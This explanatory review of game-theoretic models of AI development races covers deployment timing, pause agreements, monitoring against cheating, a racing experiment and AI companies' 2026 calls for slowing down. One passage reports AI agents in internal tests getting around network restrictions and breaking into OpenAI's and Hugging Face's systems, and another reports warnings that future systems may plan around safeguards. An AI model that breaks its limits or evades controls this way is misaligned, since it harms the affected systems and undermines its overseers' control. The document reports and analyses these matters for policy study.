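But a year's wait is hard to maintain if the states can act at short notice. Suppose each could deploy a month before the agreed date, when π is 73.75 percent. Deploying then would turn an even chance of the prize into a certainty, a gain worth 31.25, and would add only 1.25 percentage points of danger. Waiting for the last month is therefore worthwhile only if D exceeds 2,500. With a day's notice, D would have to be far larger. The cancellation is close to correct when a rival can deploy almost immediately, but misleading when deployment takes long enough for safety to improve noticeably.

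Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, reaches a similar result for two firms whose products become better and safer with time. The public bears the harm from a poor product, and the first firm to release gets the larger share of the market. Suppose the first firm gets 70 percent, the discount rate is 5 percent a year, and each product closes its remaining quality gap at a rate of 50 percent a year. By Qi's formulas, a monopolist would develop its product for 4.8 years, but with two firms the first release comes after about nine months. That release causes 46 percent of the harm an undeveloped product would cause, compared with less than 1 percent for the monopolist's.

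A compulsory delay can make this worse. Suppose firms must submit a finished product for six months of review and cannot improve it in the meantime. They submit it after three months instead of nine, so the release date stays the same but the harm rises from 46 to 77 percent. Qi finds that a minimum standard of quality works better because it leaves firms nothing to gain by stopping early. The delay would not have this effect if developers could keep making the product safer during the review.

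### Who gambles when waiting brings knowledge

In the races of Tan and Qi, safety improves on a known schedule. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn by chance. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and may move up a level in each period. It can also deploy the technology at any time, in any version its knowledge allows. A more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. Any version is safer if the state deploying it knows more than the version requires, and at level 3 the danger disappears.

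Winning is worth 0, a disaster −1 and losing −e, where e is enmity. This is the scale Armstrong and colleagues used, shifted down by one.

Suppose the leader is at level 2, the laggard is at level 1, and research is too slow to matter much. In each period, an attempt by the laggard has an 11 percent chance of disaster and a 3 percent chance of victory. The leader can use a version that is no more powerful but that it understands better, with a 1 percent chance of disaster and a 13 percent chance of victory. An attempt that decides the race ends in disaster 79 percent of the time if the laggard makes it, compared with 7 percent if the leader does.

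With an enmity of 0.5, the laggard expects a payoff of −0.54 if it leaves the race to the leader and −0.79 if its own attempt decides the race, so it stays out. With an enmity of 0.9, staying out is worth −0.91, so the laggard prefers to make its own attempt. The chance of disaster is then about 43 percent. If the laggard caught up, it could also use the safer version, and the chance would fall to about 7 percent.

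A close race can therefore be safer than an unequal one, but only if the laggard is both hostile and capable. A laggard with little chance of winning even by cutting corners waits, and catching up would add danger by bringing it back into the race. Stafford and colleagues suggest that other countries might reduce the risk from a frustrated laggard by helping it catch up or helping the leader get further ahead. They would rather reduce the enmity between the two, since reducing it never makes the race more dangerous in their model.

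Waiting for complete safety is rare even between equals. Two states at level 2 each have an even chance of reaching level 3 first, so each faces an expected loss of e/2 from waiting, where e is the level of enmity. A state that deploys the safer version alone faces a 7 percent chance of disaster. Both will therefore wait only if enmity is below about 0.14.

Because of the trade-off between power and safety, better safety research can raise the overall risk of disaster. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and the most powerful version a state can build has a 21 percent chance of disaster each time it is deployed. Both states therefore hold back while one is ahead, and their numbers imply an overall risk of about 4 percent. If safety research cuts the 21 percent to 16, both states deploy their most powerful versions at once, and the overall risk rises to about 17 percent. In Gan's race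 among laboratories, faster development canceled only part of the benefit of better safety research, but here the states' response more than cancels the benefit, because a small improvement moves them from waiting to deploying.

Making the technology safer can raise the risk only if the danger was keeping states from deploying it. If they would deploy it anyway, which is more likely when enmity is high, safer technology lowers the risk. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share a partial advance until it can be combined with others, or focus on making less powerful versions safer.

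### Short races and long ones

Whether regulation helps can also depend on the length of the race. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which developers need W steps to win a prize B and earn income from their products at each step. Developers who ignore safety work s times as fast and avoid the cost of precautions, but with probability p they suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. Over time, developers copy those who do better.

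In a short race the prize matters far more than the income. Two careful developers earn an average of B/2W each per step. Two careless ones earn (1 − p)sB/2W, because they finish sooner but may lose everything. Caution is better for the pair if

p > 1 − 1/s.

A careless developer does better still against a careful one. It takes the whole prize unless it suffers a setback, so its average payoff is (1 − p)sB/W, while its rival gets nothing. Caution therefore spreads by imitation only if p > 1 − 1/(3s).

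If careless work is 1.5 times as fast as careful work, the two risk thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Below 33 percent, speed is worth the risk, and a rule enforcing caution would leave developers worse off. Between 33 and 78 percent, regulation helps because developers become careless even though they would all earn more by being careful. Above 78 percent, they are careful without regulation.

In a very long race the prize hardly matters, and developers can be too careful rather than too careless. In one example from Han and colleagues, two developers share an income of 4 at each step and precautions cost each of them 1, so two careful developers earn 1 each. Careless work carries a 10 percent risk of a setback, and inspectors detect it half the time, which costs the developer that step's income. Two careless developers would still earn 1.35 each, or 1.8 each if there were no inspections.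 But even with inspections, developers tend to become careful, because a careful developer takes the whole market whenever inspectors catch its rival. Han and colleagues conclude that society should encourage risk-taking in such cases.

These gains are weak evidence for speeding up a technology that could kill people outside the race. "Welfare" in the model means the developers' average payoff, and in the main version a setback hurts only the developer that took the risk. Han and colleagues find similar zones when the racers share the damage, but the model still leaves out the public's losses. The probability of a setback is also the same in a short race as in a long one, so finishing later makes nobody safer. The model supports speed where failures do limited damage and the developers bear it.

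### A rival that keeps going

A developer that wants to use extra time for safety must also consider what its rivals do with that time. Gan adds a second country to his takeoff model, a follower that starts six months behind the leader and never slows down. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which is the knowledge it picks up from the leader. Diffusion closes about 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month and at first provides 81 percent of the follower's progress.

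If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, not six, because there is less left to learn from the leader as the gap closes. If the follower's own research advances at a steady rate a, diffusion closes a share δ of the gap each month, and the gap is G when the leader stops, the catch-up time is

ln(1 + δG/a)/δ.

A leader can therefore pause, but only for a limited time. It also cannot adopt the slow pace that would suit its laboratories if they had no foreign rival. At that pace, the leader would devote 0.06 percent of its computing power to capability research, and the follower would overtake it in less than 14 months. The leader has to devote about 0.85 percent to stay ahead.

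Some rules make the leader's own development safer but raise the risk for the world. The table gives the chance of a catastrophe in either country. In the first two columns of figures, all danger ends when one country completes the takeoff, perhaps because it can then protect everyone. In the last column, the other country continues and remains dangerous.

| Leader's policy | Catastrophe, danger ends with first arrival | Part caused by the follower | Catastrophe, both countries finish |
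|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 13% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 10% | 94% |
| 5% of computing power for capability, 25% for safety | 41% | 31% | 86% |
| Limit on monthly hazard | 97% | 47% | 99% |
| Researchers must use older models | 87% | 36% | 97% |

By Gan's numbers, speed is the better choice only late in the takeoff, even against a rival that never waits. Without a follower, the limit on hazard would lower the leader's risk from 75 to 65 percent, and the rule on older models would lower it to 68 percent. Both rules slow the leader mainly near the end of takeoff, when its systems are most dangerous and the follower has time to build equally dangerous ones. The early pause slows the leader before either country has such systems.

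The last column shows a weaker case for restraint by one country. If the follower finishes its own takeoff regardless, the leader's pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 percent. But if the leader shares its safety knowledge and the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the same pause leaves a risk of 47 percent.

### An agreement that runs out of time

If both countries pause, neither loses ground to the other. In Gan's model, a joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7 percent and a pause of 36 months lowers it to 2.3 percent, provided the first arrival ends the danger. But each country has a reason to cheat by advancing in secret, and the time available to respond shrinks even if both keep to the agreement, because computing power keeps growing. A follower that starts cheating at the beginning of the pause needs 12 months to reach the leader's level, one that starts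 at month 12 needs 8.6 months, and one that starts at month 24 needs 5.7 months.

Gan uses four payoffs for each country to work out how long an agreement could last. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5, cheating without a response 3.2, an open race 1.0, and waiting while the other country advances 0.6. If inspectors discover cheating in time, the other country restarts and both end up in the open race.

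Cheating is therefore worth no more than cooperating if its chance of going undetected is at most (2.5 − 1.0)/(3.2 − 1.0), or 68 percent. If inspectors make discoveries at a rate of m a month and the other country has w months to respond, cheating goes undetected with probability e^(−mw), so deterring it requires mw to be at least 0.383. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from avoiding the race, so m can be at most 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 6.9 months. After month 18.9, the follower's catch-up time is less than this minimum, and the countries would no longer agree to enough monitoring to deter cheating.

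Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it would prevent an agreement from the start. If the agreement also required the follower to match the leader's safety research, cooperation would be worth more and could last until month 25.5. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to close a six-month gap, so the original terms would never work.

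Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, and the date is sensitive to them. With the risks from his takeoff scenario instead, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before that, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart, so its threat to restart is not credible.

The game also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is a decisive success. In the takeoff model, the leader would still finish first, at month 39.6, even if the follower cheated from the start of a 36-month pause and the leader did nothing until the pause ended. The shrinking response time matters most if a country could turn a temporary lead into a lasting advantage.

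### The case for racing, and the case for pausing from behind

Similar arguments have appeared on internet forums. In *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, niplav (2024) simulated an American decision to race China to transformative AI and was surprised to find that racing was better than not racing. But trying to set up an international project was better than racing if the attempt had at least a 20 percent chance of success. niplav assumed that such a project would cut the risk of doom from 10 to 2 percent but cause a long delay.

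One reader objected that the simulation made a Chinese victory certain if the United States did not race, although the United States might slow down and still win, or China might slow down in response. niplav agreed and said the model left out such reactions because they were hard to quantify. Another reader argued that a country can press for a joint project and keep racing until its rival agrees, so it need not choose between the two policies. The result therefore supports racing over giving up, but few people who favor a pause recommend giving up.

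*Counter-considerations on AI arms races* argues that a country can finish a race ahead of China and still be no better off than it would have been without the race. *Against racing to AGI* goes further, arguing that racing is in nobody's interest because seeking cooperation is a better option. *China won't win the AI race* grants that carefully chosen assumptions can justify racing when coordination is impossible, but calls the argument sloppy and such a race deeply regrettable.

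*Pause from behind* argues that the laggard should slow down first, whereas the usual debate is about whether the leader should. A laggard with no chance of winning gives up nothing by stopping, and the leader may then feel safe enough to pause as well. If there is a 30 percent chance that the leader responds with a pause that cuts the danger by 10 percentage points, the laggard lowers the expected danger by three percentage points by stopping.

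The argument holds only if the laggard cannot catch up at current speeds, the leader will not slow down enough on its own to be overtaken, the laggard prefers living under the leader to an AI takeover, and there is no worthwhile prize for coming second. The leader must also be able to see whether the laggard has restarted, and must be sure of staying ahead if both restart, even if someone discovers a new way to build AI during the pause.

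Even a small chance of winning can make racing the better choice for the laggard. Suppose that winning is worth 1, losing 0.5 and a catastrophe −1, and that the danger is 40 percent if the leader does not pause. With the same 30 percent chance of a response, the laggard should pause only if racing would give it less than a 15 percent chance of winning. If a catastrophe is worth 0 instead of −1, that threshold falls to 5 percent. Stafford and colleagues' frustrated laggard, which gambles because it still has some chance of winning, would not pause.

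The leader's conditions also become harder to meet over time. In Gan's example, a leader that took four months to notice a restart would lose a third of its response time at the start of a pause, but 70 percent after two years. *Pause from behind* recommends the strategy only for desperate situations in which the race is already nearly decided. Trying to create such a situation, for instance by having the leader race harder so that the laggard gives up, would make the world more dangerous if the laggard kept going.

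## What evidence is there on changing danger and on how racers behave?

The models rely on assumptions about how much safer a technology becomes during a delay and how rivals respond to restraint. The evidence about safety is mostly expert judgment, while the evidence about rivals comes from an experiment with paid volunteers and from what developers have said and done.

### Where the risk estimates come from

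Gan's calculations assume a risk of 75 percent at full speed and about 40 percent under regulation. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives these numbers "for the sake of example", to illustrate what outside assessors might conclude. The group worked out its proposals in about a week and calls itself "highly uncertain" about how fast takeoff would be and how hard it is to make AI safe. Its members' median forecasts for AI that fully automates coding, which marks the start of the takeoff, range from 2027 to 2030.

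The gap between 75 and 40 percent matters as much as the 75 percent itself, because Gan used it to derive the strength of safety research. If the example had put the risk under regulation at 60 percent, a month of research would remove 3.6 percent of later hazard in his equation, instead of 8.3 percent. No policy could then meet both of the limits described earlier, on monthly hazard and on delay.

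Most other estimates of the total risk are lower. Gan cites a forecasting group, Samotsvety, and surveys of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. Globaia's *Interactive Artificial Intelligence Observatory* reports the view of LEAP, an expert panel. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) quotes a figure from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, and The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* quotes one from Dario Amodei, the company's CEO.

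| Source of estimate | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's example | Irreversible AI takeover during a full-speed takeoff | 75% |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 | 25% |
| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Hubinger | AI kills everyone within a decade | Above 10% |
| Surveys of AI researchers | Extinction or permanent loss of control | 5–10% (medians) |
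| LEAP panel, 2026 | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 5% |

These estimates are hard to compare. The 75 percent estimate applies only if takeoff happens at full speed, while most of the others also cover futures in which AI develops slowly or safely. Estimates also depend on who is asked and how the question describes the disaster.

All of these figures describe how large the danger is, not how quickly it would fall. McAleese guessed that a year of safety research would lower a 50 percent danger to 49 percent. At the rate in Gan's scenario, a year would lower the same danger to about 22 percent. People who agree on the size of the danger can therefore disagree about whether to wait.

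### Is safety research keeping up?

Nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. Amodei thinks the amount has risen. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that he saw little point in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently on their own or to deceive people in significant ways. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). The AI Futures Project likewise expects extra time to be most valuable late in takeoff, when AI can do more of the safety research. Both views support Bostrom's assumption that progress speeds up once researchers have stronger systems to study. Gan considers Amodei's argument a reason for optimism but thinks it doesn't provide a number that a regulator could use.

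Recent reports on oversight are less encouraging. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. The same month, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of AI models, said that explaining them completely had proved difficult. The team now focuses on more limited tools, some of which already help to monitor models but are not yet reliable enough to be the main defense.

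An incident at OpenAI showed how oversight can lag. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in its internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of another company, Hugging Face. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that engineers saw some of the unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. A scientific panel set up by the United Nations warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable systems.

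None of this shows that waiting would make AI more dangerous. The reports compare newer models with older ones, whereas p(t) in the two-developer model describes how dangerous the same invention would be at different dates. The newest system can become more dangerous every year even while researchers make any given system safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the evidence suggests the frontier is moving away from the safety threshold, which is a reason to slow the frontier if safety research can continue.

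How much a slowdown would help depends on whether lessons learned today will apply to stronger systems. The UN panel warned that they may not, because future systems may understand the safeguards and plan around them. In Gan's scenario, losing half of the early knowledge roughly doubled the risk that remained after an early pause.

### An experiment with two racers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of online volunteers played the heads of two competing technology companies. In each round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more in that round. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead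 at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

A winner who had chosen unsafe development could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk rose in proportion to the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. After every round, players saw each other's choices, earnings, risk and progress.

The researchers recruited 471 people, and their main analysis covers 338 of them in 172 pairs. The last three columns below, worked out from the rules, show how many points a player could expect from a nine-round race.

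| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices | Both always safe | One unsafe choice against a rival who is always safe | Both always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 59 | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 59 | 103 | 27 |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 59 | 99 | 7 |

One unsafe choice puts a player half a step ahead, enough to win the whole prize, and adds at most 10 percentage points of risk. The rival can catch up by making the same choice. This closely resembles the ratchet in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, and may explain why people chose unsafe development more than half the time even when the maximum risk was 90 percent.

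Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to affect how they played. The results supported neither prediction. The 60 and 90 percent groups differed by only 0.03 standard deviations.

The 10 percent group took about a third of a standard deviation more risk. But the researchers added this group after seeing the first results, and 69 percent of its members were from South Africa, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the other groups. The differences between the three groups are not statistically significant in the analyses that adjust for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

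The rival's last move was a better predictor. In the main analysis, a player with a 50 percent chance of choosing unsafe development after a safe move by the rival would have about a 70 percent chance after an unsafe one. A second analysis allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the race. In that analysis, the rise for a player whose own last choice was safe is smaller, from 50 to 57 percent, and just short of statistical significance.

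Despite the paper's title, the evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker. When both players had just chosen safely, being a step behind instead of level raised a 50 percent chance of an unsafe choice to about 57 percent. This result is statistically significant only in an analysis that also accounts for each player's first move. In a simpler analysis, the players who were ahead took slightly more risks. The evidence slightly supports the frustrated laggard described by Stafford and colleagues, but it doesn't settle whether followers usually take more risks.

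Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so a new experiment should test them. The response to a rival's move is the more believable of the two, because people also tend to copy each other in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments. In a simulation based on the experiment, starting safely and then copying the rival was the most successful strategy when the maximum risk was 90 percent, while always choosing unsafe development did best when it was 10 percent.

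### From volunteers to companies

Companies also respond to their rivals, but they often learn what those rivals are doing much later. They have far more than £2 at stake, and they answer to investors, regulators and staff. Unlike the volunteers, they can also negotiate.

The experiment also differed in that a setback hurt only the winner, so a player's only reason to fear a reckless rival was that the rival might win. A catastrophe that harmed everyone would give players more reason to be careful, but it could also make them more anxious to stop a careless rival from winning.

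The players could not affect when the race ended, and unsafe development did not become safer with time. The experiment therefore tests whether racers respond to each other, but not whether they would slow down to give safety research more time.

### What developers say they want

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei both supported a pause, provided all their competitors joined it. The same month, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) called for a sober discussion of AI's risks without "doomerism". The blogger thezvi reviewed the essay in *On The Adolescence of Technology* and concluded that Amodei was still committed to racing because he expected others to go ahead regardless. A developer can consistently hold both positions, wanting everyone to pause while expecting that nobody will.

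Calls for restraint grew stronger during the year. In June, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development, Semafor reported. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), it asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary.

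On September 12, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow down now so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote, "Dario is right." Hassabis supported the general direction but said the details needed work. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

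None of them promised to slow down alone. Anthropic did, on its own, give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and OpenAI agreed to do the same. In Amodei's plan, limits on speed come later, through coordination among companies in democratic countries and then with authoritarian governments. He also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk said that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

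Critics objected for opposite reasons. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. President Trump said that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already ahead.

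### Which payoffs fit these statements?

If the developers mean what they say, they would rather all go slowly than all race. That preference rules out the low-hazard case in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms earn more by racing together. None of the developers has offered to slow down alone, so they do not seem to be in the case where going slowly is best whatever the rival does.

The two remaining possibilities are a prisoner's dilemma and a game in which each developer wants to do the same as its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) favors the prisoner's dilemma, but a developer in either game could honestly say that it would pause if everyone else did. It would be more informative to know what the developer would do if its rivals had paused and nobody could check whether it had.

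The demand for outside evaluators suggests that the companies expect some temptation to cheat. Amodei argues that voluntary standards will work better if evaluators can verify them. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms can keep to a safe pace if they discover each other's progress soon enough. It also fits Gan's model, in which each laboratory prefers the common rule but would break a voluntary pledge. Verification can be enough in Fudenberg and Koh's model but not in Gan's, because Gan's laboratories cannot respond when a rival speeds up.

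Amodei's condition about China resembles Gan's model of two countries, in which the leader can slow down only while its lead lasts. Amodei believes that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because it would have less to copy. An American halt could therefore gain about one extra year, but probably not two unless China slowed down too.

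Amodei's argument also depends on the date of invention. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers do. A static model can include this dependence, as Armstrong and colleagues' model does through each team's precautions. But it omits the claim in Amodei's September essay that the same developers could build a safer system if they had more time.

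### How much weight do the statements deserve?

A company that promises to pause if everyone else does doesn't have to change anything while the others continue. A company that doesn't intend to pause could make the same promise to look responsible or to encourage rules that protect it from new competitors. The Business Times notes that some people have dismissed the companies' warnings as marketing. The employees' statement is somewhat better evidence because people at rival companies signed it, but it asked only for the ability to slow down.

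Actions that could lose a company money are stronger evidence than its statements. Axios reported that the July security breach led OpenAI to pause its own model training. Zee News' *It can take over the internet* (2026) reports that Altman later said safety concerns made 2026 a bad time for OpenAI to sell shares to the public. Both decisions could have cost the company money, but a breach may force any company to stop work for a while, and a company may have several reasons to delay a share sale.

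Other actions suggest that the companies are moving fast. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic made agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. According to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, xAI raised $20 billion to expand its infrastructure and AI development. The White House Accord, which the companies signed later in September, set no limit on speed.

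The calls for restraint can be sincere despite this spending, because in a prisoner's dilemma a company that wants everyone to slow down still races until they all agree to. But once a company has promised to pay for years of computing power, slowing down may cost it more, so a preference stated in September 2026 might not last.

A stronger test would be whether companies sign a binding speed limit that takes effect only when all their main rivals sign it too. A company that prefers a joint slowdown would have little to lose by signing, while one that claims to prefer it but would rather race would risk having to slow down.
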